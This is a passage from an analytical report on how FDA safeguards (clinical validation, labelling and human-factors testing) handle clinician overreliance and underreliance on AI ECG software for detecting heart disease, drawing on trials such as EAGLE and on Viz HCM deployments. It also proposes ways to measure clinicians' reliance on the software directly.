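Because this software doesn't name a disease, no scan can confirm that a flag was right. If a flagged patient survives, the flag may have been a false alarm or the alert may have saved them. The trial's main results also don't show whether doctors ordered fewer tests for unflagged patients. Still, the alerts reduced total deaths, which include any caused by missed follow-up. That total could hide smaller harms to unflagged patients. Randomising individual patients also creates the same difficulty as in Tsai and colleagues' trial.

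### When the total number of scans stays the same

Ahmed and colleagues combined EAGLE and the 2025 Taiwanese trial with a third trial, which screened pregnant women and new mothers in Nigeria. Patients in the AI groups were 1.36 times as likely to receive a new diagnosis of low ejection fraction (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 1.64). The Nigerian trial provides no evidence about doctors' decisions because its protocol required a scan for every woman in the AI group. In the other two trials combined, the total number of scans hardly differed between groups (ratio 1.02, 0.96 to 1.09).

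Ahmed and colleagues interpret this as better targeting and suggest that AI could reduce scans that doctors order because of intuition or vague symptoms. That would save money but could also cause omission errors, because a patient with vague symptoms and no flag may still have the disease. The missed scan would be hard to detect from the total number of scans, which would also include additional scans for flagged patients.

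The separate counts suggest that this did not happen in either trial, since unflagged patients had about as many scans with the software as without it. Ahmed and colleagues rated the evidence on scans as low certainty in their table but moderate in the text. Two further trials had not reported results by September 2026.

### Viz HCM in hospitals

In *Real-World Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiographic Analysis to Diagnose Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy*, Desai, Jadam and colleagues (2025) analysed the ECGs of 45,873 patients at the Cleveland Clinic between February and November 2024. The AI tool Viz HCM flagged 1,265 of these patients. Of those flagged, 511 had confirmed hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (HCM), 63 received a new diagnosis of HCM and 691 had another diagnosis.

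About 45% of flagged patients had HCM, but most of them had already been diagnosed. Among the other 754 flagged patients, the software helped doctors find one new case for every 12 flags. It falsely flagged 691 patients, about 1.5% of those without known HCM, compared with 0.9% in the validation study. The Cleveland Clinic is a specialist centre, and many of its patients probably have other heart problems that alter the ECG.

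Follow-up can be useful even when a flag appears to be false. BriefGlance's *Viz.ai Data Suggests AI ECG Screening Could Identify HCM Years Earlier* reports a company-presented study in which 13% of patients with apparently false flags developed HCM over an average of 2.74 years. If that finding is correct, some flags may detect the disease before an echocardiogram can. Viz.ai suggests repeating the echocardiogram, which could help those patients, but most people with such a flag would have another scan and still not have HCM. The claim would be more convincing with a comparison group of similar patients who had no flag.

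In another study, researchers introduced Viz HCM at five US health systems in 2023 to look for undiagnosed hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (HCM). According to EMJ's *AI-Enabled ECG Helps Identify Undiagnosed Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy*, the software flagged about 3% of nearly 146,000 ECGs, and clinicians reviewed just under 70% of the flags. The researchers enrolled 217 patients for follow-up, and 17 of them were newly diagnosed with HCM. The median time from the ECG to imaging that suggested HCM was just over seven days.

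Those percentages imply roughly 4,400 flags, or about 260 for every new diagnosis. Fewer than 260 people had a needless scan for each diagnosis, because one patient can have several flagged ECGs, clinicians left many flags unopened, and not every patient met the study's criteria. The burden fell mostly on the people who had to review the flags.

During the study, the researchers changed the threshold for raising a flag, which nearly halved the share of ECGs flagged. The share of reviewed flags that led to enrolment did not fall. EMJ presents this as reducing alerts without sacrificing yield, but this yield is per reviewed flag, not the total number of patients found. If the number of flags halves and each is as productive as before, clinicians will find half as many patients unless they review a larger share of the flags.

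Neither study had a comparison group of doctors working without the software, so neither could show whether its use led to fewer scans for unflagged patients. Viz.ai's registry of about 500 patients can't show this either, because it enrols people the software has flagged, according to Find Trial's *VIZ ACCESS HCM multi-site registry of patients with ECG alerts*. The registered plan for Veeva's *Viz HCM ECG Assist Utilization Workflow Pilot* covers the share of notifications that users view and the tests that follow. It also compares the number of HCM diagnoses in the six months before installation with the number of flagged and confirmed cases afterwards. As in the earlier example of 200 people with HCM, the number of diagnoses can rise while patients with clear reasons for a scan go without one.

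### Flagged patients who never had a scan

In EAGLE, 349 of the 692 flagged patients had no scan, even though their clinicians received emails and reminders. For *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* (2022), Barry, Zhu and colleagues interviewed 29 clinicians from the five teams that followed the flags most often and the five that followed them least. All of them could explain what the software did and what it was for, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason clinicians ignored flags.

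Some clinicians had good medical reasons for not acting on a flag. One received a flag for a patient with end-stage liver failure, for whom treating a weak heart may not have been a priority, so not acting was probably sound judgement. Not acting was probably also reasonable for a patient with known heart disease if a recent echocardiogram had already measured how well the heart was pumping.

Doctors can come to underrely on AI flags when they judge a flag unhelpful for one patient and assume the same for the next. One clinician "started almost disregarding" the flags after a couple of them were for people with known heart disease. Those flags may have added nothing to those patients' care, but that was weak evidence about whether a flag would be useful for a patient whose heart nobody had examined.

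Other reasons had little to do with the patient's risk. The emails arrived outside the medical records system, so clinicians had to look up each patient separately. The software notified the primary care doctor even when someone in the emergency department had ordered the ECG, and some doctors weren't sure who was responsible. Because a flag often arrived when no appointment was due, following it up could mean an extra half-hour phone call. Clinicians also worried about the cost of scans and about delaying scans for patients who needed them more urgently.

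A doctor who ignores a flag because a colleague seems responsible for it has not really decided how much weight to give it. The effect on the patient is the same as underreliance, but trusting the software more would not solve the problem. The hospital would have to assign each flag to someone and give that person time to handle it.

Doctors in EAGLE do not seem to have simply left out the patients least likely to have a low ejection fraction, so some of the 349 unscanned patients probably had one too. If doctors had scanned the likeliest cases first, the additional scans that the alerts prompted should have found a smaller share of cases than the scans of flagged patients under usual care. Those additional scans found a roughly estimated 50 cases in 115, or 43%, compared with 38% under usual care.

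Clinicians using Viz HCM at the five health systems never reviewed about 30% of the flags. Because nobody opened these flags, the lack of follow-up can't reflect sound judgement about the patients. If the unreviewed flags had led to diagnoses at the same rate as the others, there would have been about seven more diagnoses. Nearly all users in Viz.ai's usability test acknowledged the flag, but reviewing a notification on a working day is a different task, so the review rate of about 70% is more relevant to patients.

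Ranking the flags could help clinicians who don't have time for all of them. Mount Sinai's *AI Algorithm Can Help Identify High-Risk Heart Patients* (2025) describes how researchers assigned numerical probabilities to Viz HCM's findings. A clinician with 20 notifications could then start with the patients most likely to have HCM, though patients low on the list could wait indefinitely.

### Why adverse-event reports seldom reveal overreliance

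FDA also learns about problems from reports of harm. A manufacturer must report to the agency when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, including through user error. If a cardiologist cancelled a scan because no flag appeared and the patient died of HCM, the death could be reportable, but someone would first have to connect it with the software.

Suppose the young woman's cardiologist cancels her scan and she collapses four years later. The doctors who treat her discover HCM and can see an old ECG and a cancelled appointment in her records, but they may not know that the software analysed the ECG or that the lack of an alert influenced the cardiologist. The cardiologist may not remember either, and has little incentive to report their own mistake.

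Even if the doctors work out what happened, they may see nothing wrong with the device. Malfunction reports normally concern devices that did not perform as intended, and Viz HCM's published accuracy allows for missed cases, so another missed case is consistent with its specifications.

Serious harm would also be rare at any one hospital. In the earlier example, 19 people with HCM missed a scan they would otherwise have had, because doctors scanned only flagged patients. If 1% of them had a serious event each year (an invented figure), the hospital would see about one every five years. Needless scans are more common but even less likely to appear in the reports, because ultrasound rarely injures anyone.

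Researchers can look for these cases in medical records instead of waiting for reports. Researchers in the Swedish study of wrong ECG readings did this for a different kind of software. They could trace the patients who had wrongly taken anticoagulants because the reading and the prescription were both on record.

A hospital could do the same for missing flags if it kept a log of every ECG the software analysed, flagged or not. It could find patients who were diagnosed with HCM after an unflagged ECG and see whether a doctor had cancelled or delayed a scan after that ECG. The doctor's notes might explain why. This would still miss patients who were never diagnosed. EAGLE's method partly avoids that problem because it compares scans, which a hospital can count without knowing who has the disease. A hospital could use the same method by introducing the software at randomly chosen clinics first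 and counting how often doctors at each clinic cancelled scans already booked.

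## Whether the three safeguards together control overreliance

The three safeguards build on one another. Clinical validation yields accuracy figures, labelling states them and adds warnings, and human-factors assessment checks that clinicians understand the result. If each step works, a cardiologist who receives a flag for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (HCM) knows roughly how reliable it is. The cardiologist still has to apply that knowledge to a particular patient, and none of FDA's controls requires the manufacturer to check whether cardiologists do so.

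### Three errors followed through the chain

Suppose 100,000 patients have routine ECGs and 200 of them have HCM. At its published accuracy, Viz HCM flags 137 of the 200, misses 63 and raises 859 false flags. Clinicians can make mistakes by accepting a false flag, overlooking a case the software missed or dismissing a correct flag.

| Error | Clinical validation | Label | User test |
|---|---|---|---|
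| A healthy patient has a scan because of a false flag | Measured how common false flags are | Calls for a full evaluation of the patient | All 16 users knew that a flag is not a diagnosis |
| A clinician drops a needed scan because the software missed the disease | Measured how often the software misses HCM | Warns against ruling out follow-up | No reported result for an unflagged patient |
| A clinician dismisses a correct flag or never opens it | Showed how far a flag raises the chance of HCM | No required warning | 15 of 16 users acknowledged the flag |

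The safeguards work best against false flags. Even a cardiologist who fully believes one will order a scan, which will correct the mistake. For missed cases, protection depends almost entirely on a warning that the cardiologist may have read months ago or not at all. For dismissed flags, the label may do some harm, because it must state that an output may not be enough to justify further testing.

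In the earlier example, the software would miss about 19 of the 60 patients with HCM whom doctors would have scanned anyway, so at most 19 could go without a scan because of false reassurance. If clinicians left 30% of the correct flags unopened, the flags for 41 patients would go unread, and 29 of those patients would have had no other reason for a scan. About 30% of all flags went unreviewed when five US health systems used Viz HCM.

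Unopened flags would therefore leave more patients without scans (29) than even the worst case of false reassurance (19). But only the 19 would be worse off than if the hospital had never bought the software. That may be why FDA listed overreliance as a risk but not underreliance. A hospital that bought the software to find more disease should worry about both.

### The case for user testing

FDA has not spelled out why a human-factors assessment should reduce overreliance. The reasoning presumably runs something like this:

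1. Clinicians overrely on an output because they misunderstand it.
2. A user test reveals these misunderstandings among all the intended users.
3. Clinicians behave after months of mostly correct outputs as they did in the test.
4. The manufacturer can remove the faults it finds by changing the design or the label.

If all four premises were true, user testing would nearly eliminate overreliance, but none is fully true. Testing can still be worthwhile if it prevents only some errors, although how many it prevents depends on how far each premise is from being true.

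### Overreliance and misinterpretation

In its documents for the class, FDA treats the first premise as if it were settled. The risk table lists overreliance, but special control (3) requires an evaluation only of misinterpretation. A manufacturer could meet this control without finding out whether anyone relies on the software too much.

In an earlier class of cardiology software, the usability control addressed the same risk that FDA had listed. The Federal Register (2022) order on the "adjunctive hemodynamic indicator with decision point" covers software that monitors a patient's circulation and notifies clinicians when they may need to act. Its risk table lists delayed or incorrect treatment "due to user misinterpretation", and its usability control is also about misinterpretation. That control is stricter than the one for notification software, because the manufacturer has to demonstrate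 that the risk "is appropriately mitigated" rather than only evaluate it. FDA may simply have reused the word "misinterpretation" when it wrote the newer rule.

The choice of word matters because when FDA publishes an order like this, the special controls go into the Code of Federal Regulations, while the risk table stays in the explanatory text. A company that designs its user test from the regulation will look for misinterpretation.

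There is good evidence that people can understand an output and still overrely on it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even after being warned that the system was unreliable.

The best defence of the premise is to read "misinterpretation" more broadly, so that it includes giving an output too much weight. For example, a cardiologist who takes a missing flag to mean that a patient with symptoms needs no scan has misunderstood what the software can show, even if she remembers the warning. Under this broader definition, the control would cover most overreliance.

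FDA could reasonably adopt that reading, but it would make the test much harder to pass. The assessor would have to observe what users do with a flag as well as ask them what it means. FDA accepted the Viz HCM test based largely on what 16 users understood and said they would do, which suggests that it had the narrower meaning in mind.

### Who takes part in the test

A user test can reveal misunderstandings only among the kinds of people who take part. Viz.ai tested cardiologists. Suppose that half the eventual users are family doctors, that 20% of them think a missing flag rules out HCM, and that no cardiologist does. One user in ten would then hold this dangerous belief, and a test of cardiologists would miss it, however many took part.

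A defender of the test could argue that this is easy to fix. With 15 family doctors in the test, the chance of including at least one who held that belief would be about 96%. The output is also very simple, so any confusion about it is likely to be common, and small tests are good at finding common problems.

The reply works for misunderstandings that people bring with them, but less well for problems that arise from their workplace. *Examining human-AI interaction in real-world healthcare beyond the laboratory* (Wekenborg, Gilbert and Kather, 2025) describes how Google Health observed clinics in Thailand that used AI to look for diabetic eye disease in photographs. The software rejected many photographs as too poor to analyse, although human readers could have screened them. Staff had more work and stress, and patients waited longer.

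A manufacturer that tested the software on clean photographs in a quiet room would have discovered none of this. Notification software could have a similar problem with ECGs. If a loose electrode spoils the recording and the software can't analyse it, the patient gets no flag, and her doctor may take that for a negative result. A test that used only good recordings could not show how doctors respond when the software can't analyse one.

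The premise is therefore reasonable if "all the intended users" means the groups that the manufacturer tested, in conditions like the ones it simulated.

### After months of use

A cardiologist responsible for 5,000 routine ECGs a year would soon build up experience with the software that participants in a user test don't have. At Viz HCM's published accuracy, and if one patient in 500 has HCM, the software would produce about 50 flags in a year, seven of them correct. It would miss about three patients with HCM, and the cardiologist would probably never find out. Over the year, the cardiologist would learn to trust the absence of a flag, which a participant can't learn to do in a single test session.

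Wekenborg and colleagues argue more broadly that usability engineering standards concentrate on laboratory settings and neglect how people adapt to AI over the medium and long term. Trust can also fall, and Strong and colleagues found studies in which it dropped sharply after clinicians saw the AI make errors, even though the AI's accuracy was within the expected range. A cardiologist who understood during the test that most flags would be false may still lose patience after seeing many of them.

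The best reply comes from the EAGLE trial, in which doctors used ECG software in live care for up to eight months. They scanned about as many of their unflagged patients as doctors without the software did. If experience with missing flags quickly made doctors careless, the trial should have shown some sign of it. A manufacturer could also argue that anyone who makes an error in the first session will probably keep making it, so an early test catches at least those people.

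That is evidence that false reassurance doesn't become common within months, but it gives little indication of what happens after three years, or with patients whose doctors already suspect the disease.

Manufacturers could find out by testing the same clinicians again after six months of use. Wekenborg and colleagues propose having clinicians answer a few short questions on their phones during or after using an AI tool and wear smartwatches that record signs of stress. This could show when a tool overloads people, but it would be a poor measure of overreliance by itself, because clinicians would be reporting how much they trust the system. Strong and colleagues caution that reliance can change while stated confidence stays the same.

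### Faults that the manufacturer can remove

When a user test finds confusing wording, the manufacturer can usually fix it and test the new version within days. Much of the value of human-factors work comes from these fixes, but the public record understates that value because FDA's summary describes only the final test.

Other causes of overreliance lie outside the product. The manufacturer can't give a cardiologist more time, make HCM more common, or change what a hospital's lawyers are likely to ask. Some promising design changes also have no effect. Strong and colleagues found two studies in which adding explanations or building the tool into the normal workflow didn't change how much clinicians relied on the AI.

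A defender of user testing can answer that it only needs to reduce overreliance. In one of Vicente and Matute's experiments, a short warning nearly halved the errors people made when the advice was wrong. Manufacturers can also work with the companies that supply hospital record systems, for instance to keep a doctor's reason for ordering a scan visible when someone cancels the scan.

This answer is right about what the argument has to prove, but a manufacturer can know that its remedy worked only by measuring what users do before and after it. If the manufacturer tests understanding instead, it will see more people answer correctly and may wrongly conclude that overreliance has fallen.

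User testing probably prevents most of the overreliance caused by a confusing screen or notice, at least among the groups tested. It offers little protection against overreliance caused by habit, workload or fear of blame.

### Updates behind an unchanged screen

Software changes after the user test, and a change in accuracy can affect how much users should rely on an output without changing anything they see. At its July 2026 briefing on human-factors submissions, FDA gave the example of a company that improves the detection algorithm in its already cleared software for detecting lesions in the digestive tract but leaves the interface unchanged. FDA puts this in the lightest submission category, and its sample text has two paragraphs, one giving the conclusion and one summarising the human-factors evaluation.

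An improvement of this kind could still mislead users of notification software. If Viz.ai lowered the cut-off for HCM so that sensitivity rose from 68.4% to 90% and specificity fell from 99.1% to 95% (the invented figures used earlier), the app would look the same.

| Among 100,000 patients, 200 with HCM | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 996 | 5,170 |
| Share of flags that are correct | About 1 in 7 | About 1 in 29 |
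| Patients with HCM whom the software misses | 63 | 20 |
| Effect of a missing flag on the odds of HCM | Divides them by about 3 | Divides them by about 9.5 |

From the day of the update, a cardiologist with years of experience would give too much weight to flags and too little to their absence. If a patient's symptoms put the chance of HCM at 10%, the absence of a flag before the update would lower it to about 3.4%, still above the assumed 2% threshold for a scan. After the update, the absence of a flag would lower it to about 1.2%, and the patient could reasonably go without a scan. The cardiologist would also be receiving five times as many flags.

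FDA replies that the categories govern only what a company submits. Andrea Fiala of FDA's human-factors team said at the briefing that manufacturers should consider human factors during development whether or not FDA sees the test data. Many must also follow ISO 13485, an international quality standard under which they define usability requirements when they design a device. FDA recommends that they keep the human-factors records even when they don't submit them.

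This is a fair answer to the concern that FDA has excused companies from testing. It is less reassuring about overreliance, because Fiala also said that companies should follow their own procedures to decide when a validation test is needed. A company that thinks human factors covers only screens and buttons will decide against a test if the screen hasn't changed, and FDA will have little reason to disagree based on the two paragraphs it receives.

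Makers of cardiology notification software probably can't use the lesion example as it stands, though. The lightest category is only for changes that don't affect the labelling. The special controls for this class require the label to report the results of performance testing, so an update that changed the software's accuracy would normally change the label. The company would then have to consider whether the update affected a critical task, such as deciding on follow-up. It might argue that the cardiologist still takes the same steps, and submit a written explanation instead of a new test.

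FDA has acknowledged elsewhere that updates can mislead users. The Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026) covers software that takes measurements from medical images and comes with a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes future modifications that the manufacturer can make without asking FDA about each one. The first device in the class was Caption Health's software, which estimates how well the heart pumps.

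FDA's table for that class lists the risk that users will misunderstand a change in the software's performance and misuse the software as a result. The manufacturer has to document the planned changes, assess their risks, and provide labelling with a version history and a description of how it will inform users. It doesn't have to test whether users notice the information or act differently because of it. For an update like the HCM one above, a notice in the app that only one flag in 29 is now correct would be the minimum, and a short repeat of the user test would be better.

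### A test of reliance itself

To measure reliance, an assessor has to know what clinicians would have decided without the software's output. A simple way to find out is to record each decision twice. A cardiologist reads a patient's records and decides whether to order or keep a scan. The assessor then reveals the output, and the cardiologist decides again.

| First decision | Output | Second decision | What it suggests |
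|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | No flag | No scan | Overreliance, if the records still justify a scan |
| No scan | Flag | Scan | Sound use, unless the records argue against a scan |
| No scan | Flag | No scan | Underreliance, unless the records argue against a scan |

The assessor has to count added and dropped scans separately. If the output led cardiologists to add 12 worthwhile scans and drop five that patients needed, the total would rise by seven and the software would look successful. The total would not show the five dropped scans, which are the harm the assessment is meant to find.

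Someone also has to decide before the user test which scans the patients' records justify. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, a study of how people come to rely on AI, points out that nobody can directly assess whether users' trust fits a system without independent evidence of how well it performs. For notification software, the clinical validation study supplies that evidence. A panel of cardiologists could use the study's accuracy figures and each patient's records to set the right decision for that patient. FDA's safeguards would then usefully depend on one another, because the validation study would provide the standard for judging users' behaviour in the test.

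Wrong outputs should be about as common in the test as in practice, or participants will quickly notice that something is wrong. This is practical with patients like those in the earlier example whose symptoms put the chance of HCM at 20%, because the software would miss the disease in about six of every 100 of them. It seems impractical with patients from the general population, where HCM is rare and only about one unflagged patient in 1,570 has it.

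The test doesn't need extra missed cases, either. An unflagged patient in this group still has about a 7% chance of HCM, so a scan is normally justified whether or not the patient turns out to have the disease. A cardiologist who skips the scan has relied too much on the lack of a flag, and the assessor can look for this with every unflagged patient in the group.

The assessor should add some flagged patients without symptoms, most of them falsely flagged, as in routine care. A few of these patients' records should contain a good reason to ignore the flag, such as a recent heart scan with no sign of HCM. Otherwise a cardiologist could handle every flagged patient correctly by ordering a scan each time.

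Recording people's first decision may make them less willing to change it, so the test could understate how much they would rely on the software in an ordinary clinic. To check for this, the assessor could randomly choose half the participants to see the output from the start and compare the two halves. People also change their minds for no particular reason. The assessor could measure how often this happens by asking for a second decision on some records without showing any output.

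### Fifty-nine decisions without an error

Suppose the manufacturer wants to rule out, with 95% confidence, that cardiologists drop a justified scan 5% of the time or more. By the method used earlier for the 16 users, the number of independent decisions, *n*, must satisfy:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The manufacturer therefore needs 59 decisions without an error. If one error occurs, it needs 93 in total, and if two occur, 124.

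Decisions by the same person aren't independent, because a cardiologist who drops one scan after trusting a missing flag will probably drop others. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of decisions by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of decisions each person makes and ρ is how strongly one person's decisions are correlated. If 16 cardiologists made four decisions each and ρ were 0.3, their 64 decisions would be worth about 34 independent ones. A test without errors would then rule out error rates above roughly 8.5%. To rule out rates above 5%, the manufacturer would need about 28 cardiologists.

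That is less than twice the number of people Viz.ai tested. The participants would need longer sessions, and a panel would have to prepare the records, but the cost would be small compared with a clinical trial. In the example of 100,000 patients, where at most 19 people could lose a scan through false reassurance, a 5% error rate would mean about one lost scan. A manufacturer that could show an error rate that low would answer FDA's concern about overreliance much better than one that could show only that its users understood the flag.

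Passing the human-factors assessment would not prove that cardiologists will behave the same way on a busy day two years later, so a hospital would still need to log the AI's outputs and any cancelled scans.

### Newer guidance on reliance

Several recent documents treat overreliance as a separate problem. The most directly relevant is *Evaluation of Human Factors-Related Risks in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a guide by Rebecca Mathias and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. The guide identifies seven risks that existing requirements only partly address, according to *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices* (2026), an announcement from TU Dresden, the lead researchers' university. It lists misinterpretation separately from badly calibrated trust and from automation bias, so a manufacturer that followed it could not treat a test for misinterpretation as a test for the other two.

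The remaining risks are loss of skill, stress caused by technology, use for conditions beyond the original purpose, and errors after the system changes or switches modes. The guide recommends that manufacturers watch for and correct overreliance after launch, and tell users clearly about changes. The guide is voluntary, and its authors have not yet tried their recommendations on real devices.

According to the consultancy Emergo by UL, FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices highlights the risk of misreading outputs even when a device is physically simple to use, and calls for evaluating the clinician and the AI as a team. For a tool that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, the manufacturer should check that clinicians understand what triggered an alert. This goes further than special control (3), but a clinician can understand what triggered an alert and still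 give it the wrong weight. It also doesn't help a doctor whose patient triggered no alert.

The draft has no force yet. FDA wrote in the Federal Register that it is "not final nor is it for implementation at this time". FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put finalising it on the second-priority list. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it is among the top priorities for fiscal 2027. Even the final version will be only a recommendation.

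FDA has also revised its decision-support software guidance, which helps companies work out whether their product is a medical device. Congress exempted some of this software in 2016. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an article from the law firm Cooley, dates the revision to 6 January 2026 and explains that software must meet four criteria to be exempt. One is that it does not analyse a medical image or signal. Viz HCM analyses an ECG, so it is a device whether or not it meets the other three.

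Overreliance matters in that guidance because clinicians are supposed to be able to independently review the basis of exempt software's advice. The law firm AGG notes in *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* that FDA warns of automation bias, especially when time is short. According to the National Law Review, FDA will now consider time pressure and the level of automation when it applies this criterion. FDA therefore treats the risk of overreliance as a reason to regulate software. Yet for the cardiology notification software that FDA does regulate, the rule on user testing refers only to misinterpretation.

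*FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, describes an August FDA discussion paper on generative AI, which writes text or produces images. The agency proposes to grade risk partly by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. It also asks whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards, including clinicians' reviews of samples. Comments are due by 19 October 2026. A similar review of notification software would be useful only if it covered what doctors did about unflagged patients, because a sample of outputs would show the software's accuracy but not how much doctors relied on it.

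The European Union's AI Act comes closest to addressing overreliance in binding law. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties, which are now due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028.

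Article 14 identifies the right risk, but awareness is a low standard. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, the students who best judged how often the AI was wrong had also accepted its wrong advice most often. A manufacturer could meet an awareness requirement with a warning and a knowledge question, but it would need to record cardiologists' decisions to show that they can override the software when they should.
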